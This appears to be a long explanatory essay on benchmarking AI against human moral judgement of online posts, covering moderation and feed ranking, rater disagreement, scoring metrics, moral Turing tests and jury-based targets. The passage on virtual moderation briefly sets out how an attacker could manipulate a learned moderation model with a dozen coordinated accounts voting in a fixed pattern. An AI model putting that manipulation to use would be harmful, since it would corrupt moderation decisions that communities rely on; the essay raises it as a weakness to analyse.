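# Measuring how well AI matches human moral judgement of online content

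## How online content is judged and what a benchmark contains

Social media platforms moderate posts, deciding whether each one stays up, comes down, or carries a label or some restriction. They also rank posts, deciding the order in which a feed shows them. Software makes a large share of both kinds of decision because there are too many posts for staff to read. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, put Twitter alone at 500 million posts a day. Many of the software's builders and critics would like it to judge posts roughly as a person would. Researchers can test whether it does with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items (here, posts) with reference judgements (here, made by people) and a scoring rule. They use the scores to compare systems.

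### One post, two systems

In an invented example, a town has approved a bike lane and a resident posts, "Everyone who voted for this lane is a brain-dead parasite."

Moderation often starts with a classifier, a model that assigns a label or a score to a single post. A well-known one is the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit released as a free tool in 2017. Platforms and researchers now use it widely, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). It takes text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) explain this number as the likelihood that an audience would perceive the text as toxic, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*.

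Suppose such a classifier gives the bike-lane post a score of 0.75. The platform must then decide how to use that score. Feerst sketches one arrangement in which the platform automatically blocks a post if the model is more than 95 percent confident, and another in which a person checks what the model has flagged and chooses whether to block, allow or warn. A platform that combines the two would send this post to a reviewer, who would check it against the written policy. Suppose the only relevant rule is similar to one from Facebook, quoted in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024), that forbids attacks on people for traits such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. That rule doesn't cover attacks on someone for voting for a bike lane, so the reviewer would leave the post up.

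It now competes for a place in other residents' feeds. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, so the next step is fairly easy to follow. For each reader and each candidate post, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

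score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The sums below for the bike-lane post and a dull notice about library opening hours use invented probabilities and invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for a report.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
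| Bike-lane insult | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Library hours | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

The insult ranks first because people are likely to reply to it. If the platform doubles the penalty for a report to −40, the insult's score drops to 0.05 and the library post ranks first. Far fewer people will then see the insult, even though the platform hasn't removed anything or rewritten a rule.

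Moderation and ranking overlap at several points. Meta says it excludes posts flagged for rule-breaking before it ranks the rest of the Facebook feed, then predicts which of the remaining posts are "problematic" and shows those lower down. X filters for spam, violence and gore after scoring posts. Some writers, including Bernstein, Christin and colleagues in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, count demotion as moderation, but it is simpler to call it ranking because the post stays available and only its position changes. A former member of Meta's AI safety staff explains in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that teams step in more readily when the company itself is recommending something than when a user has chosen to receive it. A post can therefore be acceptable to host but a poor choice to recommend, and a benchmark that only measures whether posts are "acceptable"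 misses this difference.

### Engagement as the default target

A target is the human judgement or social outcome that a system is built to match or improve. After a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means anything a user does to an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching for a while. Meta lists more than 100 prediction models behind the Facebook feed. Most of those it describes predict engagement, but one predicts whether a user would say in a survey that the post was "worth your time".

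Engagement is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. The company cares largely about whether people come back, and engagement works as a proxy for that. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order. Cunningham and colleagues report that over the next three months, the time these users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

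The critics complain that people click on things they would not choose if they stopped to think. This is hard to test, because a feed may be full of angry posts only because the user follows angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the algorithm's effect from users' choice of accounts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the users about every tweet. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure, here across the chronological tweets),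 and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen for them.

The study used only ten tweets per person, a small part of a feed, and its participants came from a US crowd-working site. The result still challenges the assumption that people want to see what they click on. The obvious fix is to rank tweets by what users say they want to see. When the researchers did this, anger and hostility fell, but the new order may have given people more of the opinions they already held.

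Platforms also have commercial reasons to hesitate. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) describes a field experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Time spent and advertising views both fell. Bernstein and colleagues report that Facebook once tried demoting posts that its users called "bad for the world" but dropped the idea because people used Facebook less. But results can depend on how long a test runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook also kept one group of users on a feed with fewer of its quality adjustments. Those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others after a month but were less active after two years, so a two-week experiment would have shown only the gain.

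### Offence, rule-breaking and what others should see

Suppose a platform wants to use human judgement instead of engagement, or alongside it. A reader of the bike-lane post could make any of three judgements: "this offends me", "this breaks the written rule" or "this should not be shown to others".

A councillor who voted for the lane is offended by the post but concedes that it does not break the policy. She thinks her neighbours should see it so that they know how its author talks about people. One of those neighbours is not offended. He agrees that the post does not break the policy, but he would rather the platform did not push it to people who never followed its author. A dataset that stored only "acceptable: yes or no" would combine their separate judgements about offence, the rule and who should see the post.

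Experiments by Pradel and colleagues show how much these judgements can differ. The researchers showed US adults an uncivil, intolerant or threatening version of a social media post and asked whether the platform should do nothing, add a warning, reduce the post's reach, remove it, or suspend the account. Participants mostly recognised the type of post they saw. For instance, they most often ranked "intolerant" first as a description of the intolerant post. But when the target was LGBTQ people, only about 11% wanted the uncivil or intolerant post removed. The threatening version, which mentioned punching them in the face, plainly broke the platforms' rules, yet almost half of participants wanted a milder response than removal (25%) or suspension (27%), or no response at all.

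Participants' answers also depended on who was attacked. Averaged over the kinds of attack, 58.2% wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ people, 36% when it was a devout Christian truck driver and 21.4% when it was billionaires. Twitter's rule against threats, as the researchers quote it, covered any "specific person or group of people". A system that learned from these answers what to remove would match public opinion quite closely but enforce the rule unevenly.

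Small changes in a question's wording can also change what raters judge. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". "Toxic" drew the broadest set of answers, including whether the comment was off-topic, which nobody had mentioned for "hateful". A rating form reproduced in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable or otherwise "somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The last part requires raters to predict how other people will behave, which is not close to any of the three judgements above. A platform that removes posts based on answers to that form is using this prediction as a proxy for rule-breaking.

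### What goes into a benchmark

A rater is a person who judges items for a dataset, and a label is one rater's recorded judgement of one item. For example, Kumar and colleagues built a dataset of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, labelled by 17,280 participants. Five raters judged each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers chose to use five raters after a pilot in which ten people rated each comment. The average of two ratings was within 10% of the ten-person average for 37% of comments. This share rose to 78% with five ratings, and adding more raters made little difference.

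The five labels still have to be combined into one reference judgement, usually the majority label, which is the judgement most raters gave. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes this as standard practice, based on the hope that a majority vote recovers the true answer. It warns that on a subjective matter like toxicity, the split may only show how likely people are to object. The majority label is the same whether raters split three to two over the bike-lane post or all five agree.

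A benchmark score depends on the choice of items as much as on the labels. In a pilot, Kumar's team found that raters agreed least about comments with middling Perspective scores, so they over-sampled that range, and half of the final dataset has scores between 0.5 and 0.8. This is sensible for studying disagreement, but it also means that a classifier will probably score worse on this dataset than on an ordinary day's posts, most of which are harmless and easy to judge.

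### The basic scores

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 break a rule according to the reference labels. A classifier flags 60 posts, of which 40 break the rule and 20 do not.

The 20 harmless posts that it flagged are false positives, and the 10 bad posts that it missed are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all posts it got right, which is 97% here (40 bad posts and 930 good ones). A program that never flags anything would still score 95%, so accuracy is not very informative when bad posts are rare. It also treats a wrongful removal and a missed threat as equally serious.

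An error rate depends on which posts it is a share of. The same 20 mistakes are 2% of the harmless posts and 33% of the flagged ones. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) cites leaked documents in which Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", while its systems missed much of the hate speech they should have caught. The 77% is presumably a share of the deletions, because a share of all harmless Arabic posts would mean that Meta had deleted most of Arabic-language Facebook.

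All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier catch more bad posts but also flag more harmless ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures performance without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad posts caught against the share of good posts wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad post scores above a randomly chosen good one. If three bad posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good posts score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve bad–good pairs. The first bad post scores above all four good ones, and the other two score above three each, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Kumar and colleagues mention a Yahoo classifier for abusive comments that reached 0.90, though its performance declined as the vocabulary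 of abuse changed.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.5 would remove none. So a good AUC does not mean that the scores can be read as probabilities. When Perspective rated comments 90% likely to be toxic, only half of Kumar's participants agreed.

All these measures also treat the reference labels as correct. If raters split three to two on a post and one in the majority changes her mind, a false positive can become a correct detection without any change to the classifier.

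### Language models as judges

According to Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since about 2016. They are now moving the work to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can follow instructions in ordinary prose. Older classifiers had to learn their target from thousands of labelled examples. A language model can work from a description, so changing the target can now be as simple as editing a sentence. For example, Bernstein and colleagues reproduce a prompt that defines support for partisan violence in one sentence and asks for a rating from 1 to 3.

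The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models have already taken over roughly half of Meta's human review requests and that they learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Models trained this way learn to reproduce those decisions, including the mistakes. A model that predicts whether readers will be offended might well take the bike-lane post down, but the same model should leave it up if told to look for attacks on protected traits.

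## The comparison with chess and Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. People compared the match with the chess champion Garry Kasparov's loss to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The winner was clear in both cases, and anyone designing a benchmark for moral judgement of posts would want a similarly clear result. Go made this possible because it had fixed rules that determined the winner, a human champion to beat, and a way for the program to practise without limit by playing itself. Moral judgement of posts has a counterpart to each of these, but usually a weaker one.

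### What takes the place of the board

The rules of Go define which moves are legal and when the game is over, and they did not change during the match. A platform's closest equivalent is its written policy, but the platform wrote that policy itself and can change it, and people still have to decide what counts as an "attack". Ranking has even less guidance, since no rule determines whether an insult about a bike lane belongs above or below a notice about library hours. The wording of the question has to provide some of the definition that rules provide in Go, and Kumar's raters interpreted even "toxic" and "hateful" differently.

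Lee resigned the four games he lost, as professionals do when they can see that they will lose on the count. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in their first game, and anyone who recounted the board would get the same result. A benchmark of posts relies instead on the majority label, which can change with the choice of raters. If 60% of all possible raters would take the bike-lane post down, a randomly chosen panel of five would still vote to keep it about 32% of the time.

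A system can also match the majority's judgement without reflecting how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger language models came close to people's aggregate preferences, but their answers were almost deterministic where people's answers were graded.

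Go players are ranked by their results, so a champion was easy to find. No such ranking exists for people who judge posts, so the human to beat could be an ordinary user, a trained reviewer, an ethicist or a whole panel. One later measure, rater equivalence, is the size of the panel needed to outscore the system.

Experts don't settle the matter either. Philosophers wrote the marking criteria for MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, and leading models did surprisingly badly on it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke the benchmark's own requirement that they be general. Rewriting those criteria to meet the requirement raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, though the exact figure deserves some caution because an AI model did the marking. The models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on how the experts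 wrote down their judgement, whereas Lee's strength at Go didn't depend on a written description of it.

Chess and Go differ most from moral judgement in how a system can practise. AlphaGo learned from human games and then from games against itself, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Self-play works because the program can compute the result of every game, so it needs only computing time to keep learning. A system that debated the bike-lane post with a copy of itself would have no such result to learn from.

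Measuring how well AI matches human moral judgement requires people, who are slow and expensive. Kumar's dataset alone took about 538,000 labels. Delphi, a model that researchers trained to make moral judgements, drew on 1.75 million human judgements, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Researchers could train a second model to predict the labels and let the first practise against it, but the first would then also learn the predictor's mistakes.

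Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, proposed something closer to self-play. Her example is a gridworld, a small simulated environment, in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The agent can practise there indefinitely, but someone must first decide how many points fair dealing is worth, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to learn by practising.

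### When a computer can check the answer

A field can do without an opponent or a champion if it has a reliable way to check results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The work produced more than 250,000 pages, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could check that much, but Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step.

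The link with games is old. Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022) introduced Lean by first discussing the chess computer Deep Blue, and quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that Lean "knows the rules of mathematics". Software can have bugs, but Hindustan Times's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of the checker in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

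Human judgement was needed only to decide exactly what the computer should check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before anyone had a proof. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result the day after its release. In a joint statement, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they said that experts had vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis and that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge proved the hypothesis exactly as worded there.

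Checking whether a classifier's answers match the reference labels is as easy as checking a formal proof, since a short script can do it. Almost all the difficulty lies in defining the problem, which a proof checker can't help with. Number theorists agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but a councillor who finds a post about bike lanes offensive and a neighbour who doesn't may never agree on what "acceptable" should mean.

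### The moral Turing test

In the original Turing test, a computer passes if human judges can't tell its replies from a person's. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation to morality. They hoped this would get around disagreements about ethical standards, because a machine could pass without giving the right answers. They also noticed that a machine might reveal itself by behaving consistently better than people do. Their alternative, the comparative moral Turing test, asks judges whether either the machine or the human is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the judges don't rate it as less moral.

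*Sponsor a "morality turing test" contest*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI, took up the idea. Its author hoped that a contest would get students and amateur programmers interested in morality. One reply pointed out that a psychopath could pass the test, since talking well about morality shows only knowledge of it. Another said that a machine could fail for saying something controversial, for instance if religious judges considered atheism immoral.

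The reply about the psychopath is less of a worry for moderation, because a platform needs a classifier to make sound decisions about posts and doesn't need it to be kind. The other reply is more troubling, because judges who penalise unpopular opinions would presumably also penalise a system for leaving such opinions up.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believe was the first systematic version of both tests. They wrote short descriptions of five moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept the best answer for each act. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for answers under 600 characters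 and used the first one it gave for each act.

The researchers then showed the ten pairs of passages to US adults, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the responses of 286 of them. At first they didn't mention computers. Participants compared the passages in each pair on ten qualities, such as intelligence and trustworthiness. A score of −10 on a quality meant that someone had preferred GPT-4's passage in all ten pairs, and +10 meant that they had preferred the other passage in all ten.

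| Quality | Median score |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | −3 |
| Rational; participant agrees with it | −2 |
| Trustworthy; virtuous; fair; a better person | −1 |
| Compassionate; emotional; biased | 0 |
| All ten qualities averaged | −1.4 |

The typical participant favoured GPT-4 by one or two passages in ten. The paper reports a large effect (r = −0.64), which mostly reflects how many participants favoured GPT-4, since few favoured it strongly. Only seven people guessed, without a hint, that some passages came from a machine.

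In the second part, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time. The share who identified it correctly ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten scenarios and was reliably above chance in nine. GPT-4 therefore failed the moral Turing test but passed the comparative one.

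### Why a better rating is not a win

GPT-4's opponents in the comparative test were students in a first philosophy course, so passing it is not equivalent to beating a world champion like Lee Sedol. The students were the best of 68, which made the test harder than it might have been, but nobody knows how GPT-4's passages would have compared with those of a judge or a priest.

The bigger difference is that participants' preferences decided the result of the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, whereas AlphaGo would still have won in Seoul if spectators had found every one of its moves ugly. Participants may have preferred things that have little to do with morality. GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. When asked how the two sources differed, 70% of participants mentioned length and the same share mentioned word choice. If people rate a more polished paragraph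 higher for the same moral view, their ratings partly measure the quality of the writing.

The scenarios were also fairly easy. Almost everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly comparing explanations of a verdict they already shared. GPT-4's lead was smaller for breaches of convention than for moral transgressions, which isn't encouraging for moderation, where many disputes are about manners.

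Making agreement with people the goal, instead of their approval, creates a different problem, because models may have already reached that goal with a result few people would compare to AlphaGo's victories. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison in which ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings (1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly).

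### Will AI improve at this as it did at chess?

In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, an essay for RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that works on democratic institutions, Prewitt (2024) contrasts value judgements with chess. Chess players improve by learning from engines, and he says they are right to trust them because success in chess is finite and objective. With values, people can only measure how well a model predicts people's answers. As the predictions improve, people may start to defer to them. Their answers will then drift towards the model's, and its score will rise even if its judgement has not improved. He expects either a sudden jump in scores from this deference or, if people keep thinking for themselves, a plateau at roughly human level.

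Findings are mixed on whether AI models match human moral judgement more closely as they improve. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human preferences about self-driving cars more closely, and that the improvement follows a power law, the kind of regular curve that describes other gains from size. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a well-known questionnaire on moral values and found that they moved further from a representative human sample as they became more capable. Both results could easily be correct, since the questions were different. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on the choice of questionnaire, which is not a problem in measuring a chess engine's progress.

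Prewitt concludes that measuring AI's value judgements will never tell us anything worth taking seriously. That seems too strong for moderation, where a test can at least show that a classifier misses threats almost everyone would want removed. His worry about drift is harder to dismiss. If reviewers consult the same models that are trained on their decisions, reviewers and models will agree more and more, and nobody will know whether the judgements of either are good. A designer could guard against this by collecting some labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

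### The case for a public target anyway

A public target gives many people the same thing to work on and makes failure hard to hide. AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game, for example, was public. Publication can also expose a flawed measure. Zhu and Lazar could find the faults in MoReBench's criteria only because its makers had released the criteria.

Another LessWrong post, *Social media alignment test*, relies on this kind of exposure. It proposes that anyone with a plan for AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want) first build a social media platform on the same principles. If the platform is both more engaging and more pro-social than existing ones, the plan deserves a look. The post argues that nobody should use a plan for a powerful AI until it passes. It calls the test "probably not necessary, certainly not sufficient", so a failure is meant to be more informative than a pass.

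Engagement is easy to count, but someone has to judge what counts as "pro-social", and the post suggests a moral parliament, a body that represents different moral views. The two parts of the test can also conflict. In the browser-extension experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced time spent, so a plan could fail the test because it made the feed more civil.

Reinecke and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the analogy in a 2023 article in *Cognitive Science*. Researchers like to measure AI against human performance, but human moral judgement often depends on intention, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to it. It may therefore be difficult to design a like-for-like comparison, whereas Lee and AlphaGo played the same game.

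*Doing the right thing for the right reason*, from the same group, tries to get around this by borrowing from research on children and animals and looking only at behaviour. An agent with a moral motive should keep doing the right thing even when it has to give up more to do so, so the researchers measure how much its behaviour changes as the sacrifice grows. This requires an agent with something to lose, and a classifier that gives the bike-lane post 0.75 loses nothing whatever score it gives.

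The objection is weaker for moderation, because a platform may not care about its software's motives. But a comparison can be unfair in other ways. For example, raters who see the whole thread may realise that the poster was joking with a friend, which a system given only the one sentence cannot do.

### What the designer has to supply

DeepMind could take almost everything it needed for a fair match from the rules and rankings of Go. The designer of a content benchmark has to decide:

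- which question raters answer (about offence, the rules or what others should see)
- which posts to include, and how many of them should be hard cases
- how much context to show, and whether people and systems see the same amount
- whose judgement counts
- what the right answer is on a contested item, where a large share of raters disagree with the majority label, and whether a system should reproduce the majority or the split
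- whether to score only the verdict, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, say is the main focus of existing tests, or the reasons as well
- how much worse it is to miss a threat than to remove a harmless joke
- which human performance a system must beat, and by how much
- how many labelled posts to release for practice and how many to keep secret
- when the labels expire, and who may correct them before then

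## Choosing whose judgement the system should match

A system that judges posts has to match somebody's judgement, and researchers and platforms have tried or proposed at least seven candidates: one trusted moderator, a written policy, the average rater, the group a post targets, a jury that the operator chooses, people who have thought hard about the question, and each user separately.

On most posts the choice makes little difference, because nearly everyone would agree. It matters on contested items, such as this Reddit comment from the dataset that Kumar and colleagues built: "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals." Its median rating was "slightly" or "moderately" toxic. The comment doesn't mention race, and some readers will see only a complaint about teenagers, but the researchers list it among examples of how even mildly toxic comments contain racism and sexism.

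### One moderator or one document

The simplest target is a single person. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed "virtual moderation", in which a trusted moderator judges a small number of comments and a model learns to predict how he would judge the rest. The model uses other users' judgements to help predict his, so a crowd can save him a lot of work but can't outvote him. Suppose the moderator reviews 200 comments. The comments Ann downvotes are nearly always ones he hides, while Bob downvotes anyone who disagrees with him. The model learns to rely on Ann's votes and ignore Bob's.

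This target is clear and easy to score, since a tester can hold back some of the moderator's decisions and count how many the model gets right. It also suits a forum whose members joined because they like how one person runs it. But the model also copies his blind spots. If he doesn't see anything racial in the hoodie comment, the model will learn to discount the votes of people who do. An attacker could also manipulate the model by opening a dozen accounts and having them vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide. Once the model has learned that the pattern means "hide", the attacker can use it against any comment he dislikes.

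One advantage of a written policy is that people can read it. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that language models have made policies much easier to enforce. He has worked in the field for nearly two decades, but he also co-founded Zentropi, which sells the kind of system he describes. Changing a policy used to require weeks or months of relabelling examples, but a language model reads the new text alongside each post. Willner says he took about an hour to build a tool that detects requests to undress real people in photographs, though he hadn't tried it on a second set of examples.

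A language model may apply a built-in standard of what is offensive instead of following the policy closely. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to avoid this. For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they added variants that differed in a single definition, for instance by removing one group from the list of protected groups. They labelled the same posts under every version. Because a post could break one policy and comply with another, the model couldn't do well by memorising which posts look bad.

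The method only works if each policy gives one clear answer for each post. To find ambiguities, the team had one AI model reword a policy and an AI labelling tool apply both wordings to the same posts. People then reviewed the posts on which the two sets of labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets matched with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that really break the rule with the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, and 1 is perfect.)

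On the team's own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.87 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that newer ones have since overtaken. Both scored 0.84 on an outside dataset. CoPE did worst on harassment, at 0.73. The AI labelling tool supplied most of the reference labels in the team's own tests, so if it misapplied a policy in the same way under both wordings, the error probably ended up in those labels.

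Requiring clear answers also limits what a policy can cover. The team left out any rule that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true, and worked only in English. Willner concedes that a machine may not be able to apply a standard like "this feels creepy". The hoodie comment is hard for the same reason. It offends people by suggesting something about who wears hoodies, and the policy's author would have to anticipate that suggestion.

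### The average rater and the people a post is about

Most datasets use the average or majority judgement of whoever labelled them. Each rater counts equally, individual quirks tend to cancel out, and nobody has to decide whose opinion matters. When people broadly agree about a post, there is no obviously better target. But in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, which deliberately included many borderline comments, all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

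Averaging removes real differences of opinion as well as individual raters' quirks, and it favours the largest group. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, worked out that the raters of a typical comment in the same dataset were 74% White. They trained a standard classifier on the combined labels and compared its predictions with individual ratings on the five-point scale. The predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters.

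In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) propose paying special attention to the people a post is about, since they suffer any harm and are likely to know most about it. One part of their system identifies the group or groups a post targets. The other predicts a rater's score from the post, a description of the rater, such as "a 55-64 year old white female who has a bachelor's degree", and the rater's answers to a survey about life online. Together, they predict how the targeted people would rate the post. A platform could then send a post to a human reviewer if most raters don't object to it but the people it targets probably would.

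The system's error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Naming the group was harder. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and got at least a partial match 81% of the time. It most often missed racial groups, which is a serious weakness for judging the hoodie comment.

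Even a system that always named the right group could go wrong by treating its members as if they all thought alike. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this. In their tests, giving the model only a rater's race did not reduce its error in predicting individual ratings, which was 0.88 points with or without it. Race helped only in combination with other information, such as whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem.

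Some groups targeted by posts also have a weak claim to judge them. The groups in the study's results include teenagers, Syrians and racists, and few people would want racists to judge whether a post attacking racism is acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve a special say and, when a post accuses one group of hurting another, which of the two to ask.

### A jury that the operator chooses

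Gordon and colleagues let whoever runs the system make these decisions. The operator describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator might ask for eight parents, equal numbers of women and men, and a mix of ethnic and religious backgrounds. The jury's makeup can also depend on the post, so that a comment about women goes to a jury with more women. The jurors are raters from an existing dataset, and the software predicts what they would say about the new post instead of asking them.

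The model predicts how a rater will judge a comment much as Netflix predicts what a viewer will think of a film, by combining her past ratings with those of similar people. The task is harder than Netflix's because a new comment has no ratings, whereas a film usually has some. The model represents the comment's text, the rater's groups and the individual rater as three lists of numbers. The numbers for the text come from a language model trained on tweets, and they let the system compare a new comment with similar ones that the rater has judged. The numbers for the groups help because most raters labelled only about 20 comments each. The numbers for the individual capture how she differs from others in her groups. The model learns from all the labels in the dataset how to turn the three lists into a predicted rating.

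These predictions missed individual raters' answers by 0.61 points on average. A version that used only the raters' demographic groups missed by 0.81, and an ordinary classifier by 0.90. Information about the individual rater therefore improved the predictions much more than demographics alone did.

To reach a verdict, the system randomly draws 100 juries that fit the operator's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. The spread of these averages shows how much the verdict depends on who is drawn.

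The researchers asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord and Reddit to design a jury, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The changed decisions were mostly about divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the decision changed, compared with 37.2% on the other comments.

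The 14% probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury. The standard classifier was a different, less accurate model, so some decisions may have changed because the new model predicted people's judgements better, regardless of who was on the jury. An ordinary day's posts would also include fewer borderline comments, so fewer decisions would change.

Still, the method is attractive because every classifier trained on human labels favours somebody's opinions, and this one lets the operator see whose they are and change them without collecting new labels. But Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they worry that platforms might blame the jury for their own decisions. Predicted jurors also never talk to each other. A real juror may change her mind when she hears from someone who has been followed around a shop for wearing a hoodie,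 but the model predicts only her first reaction.

### What people would conclude after hours of thought

Perhaps a system should match the opinion people would reach if they took their time. The research organisation Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied these "slow judgements" together. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of Mitt Romney's claim that he had cut the size of government as governor of Massachusetts. Anyone can guess whether the claim is true, but being confident takes research.

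People usually trust their considered opinions more than their quick reactions, which platforms already collect in large numbers as clicks and likes. Considered opinions take much longer to collect. Ought suggests that one slow judgement could take five hours, and at that rate the 538,000 labels in the toxicity dataset would have taken about 2.7 million hours. The researchers proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then having a model learn when the quick ones are a good guide.

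Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried this with two tasks. In the first, people judged claims about quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it and 180 more after that. In the second, they could search the web while judging whether politicians' statements were true, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements.

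The researchers then tested how well algorithms could predict the final answers, using mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and answer, so lower is better).

| Method | Estimating quantities | Checking political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all the slow answers in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, trained with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

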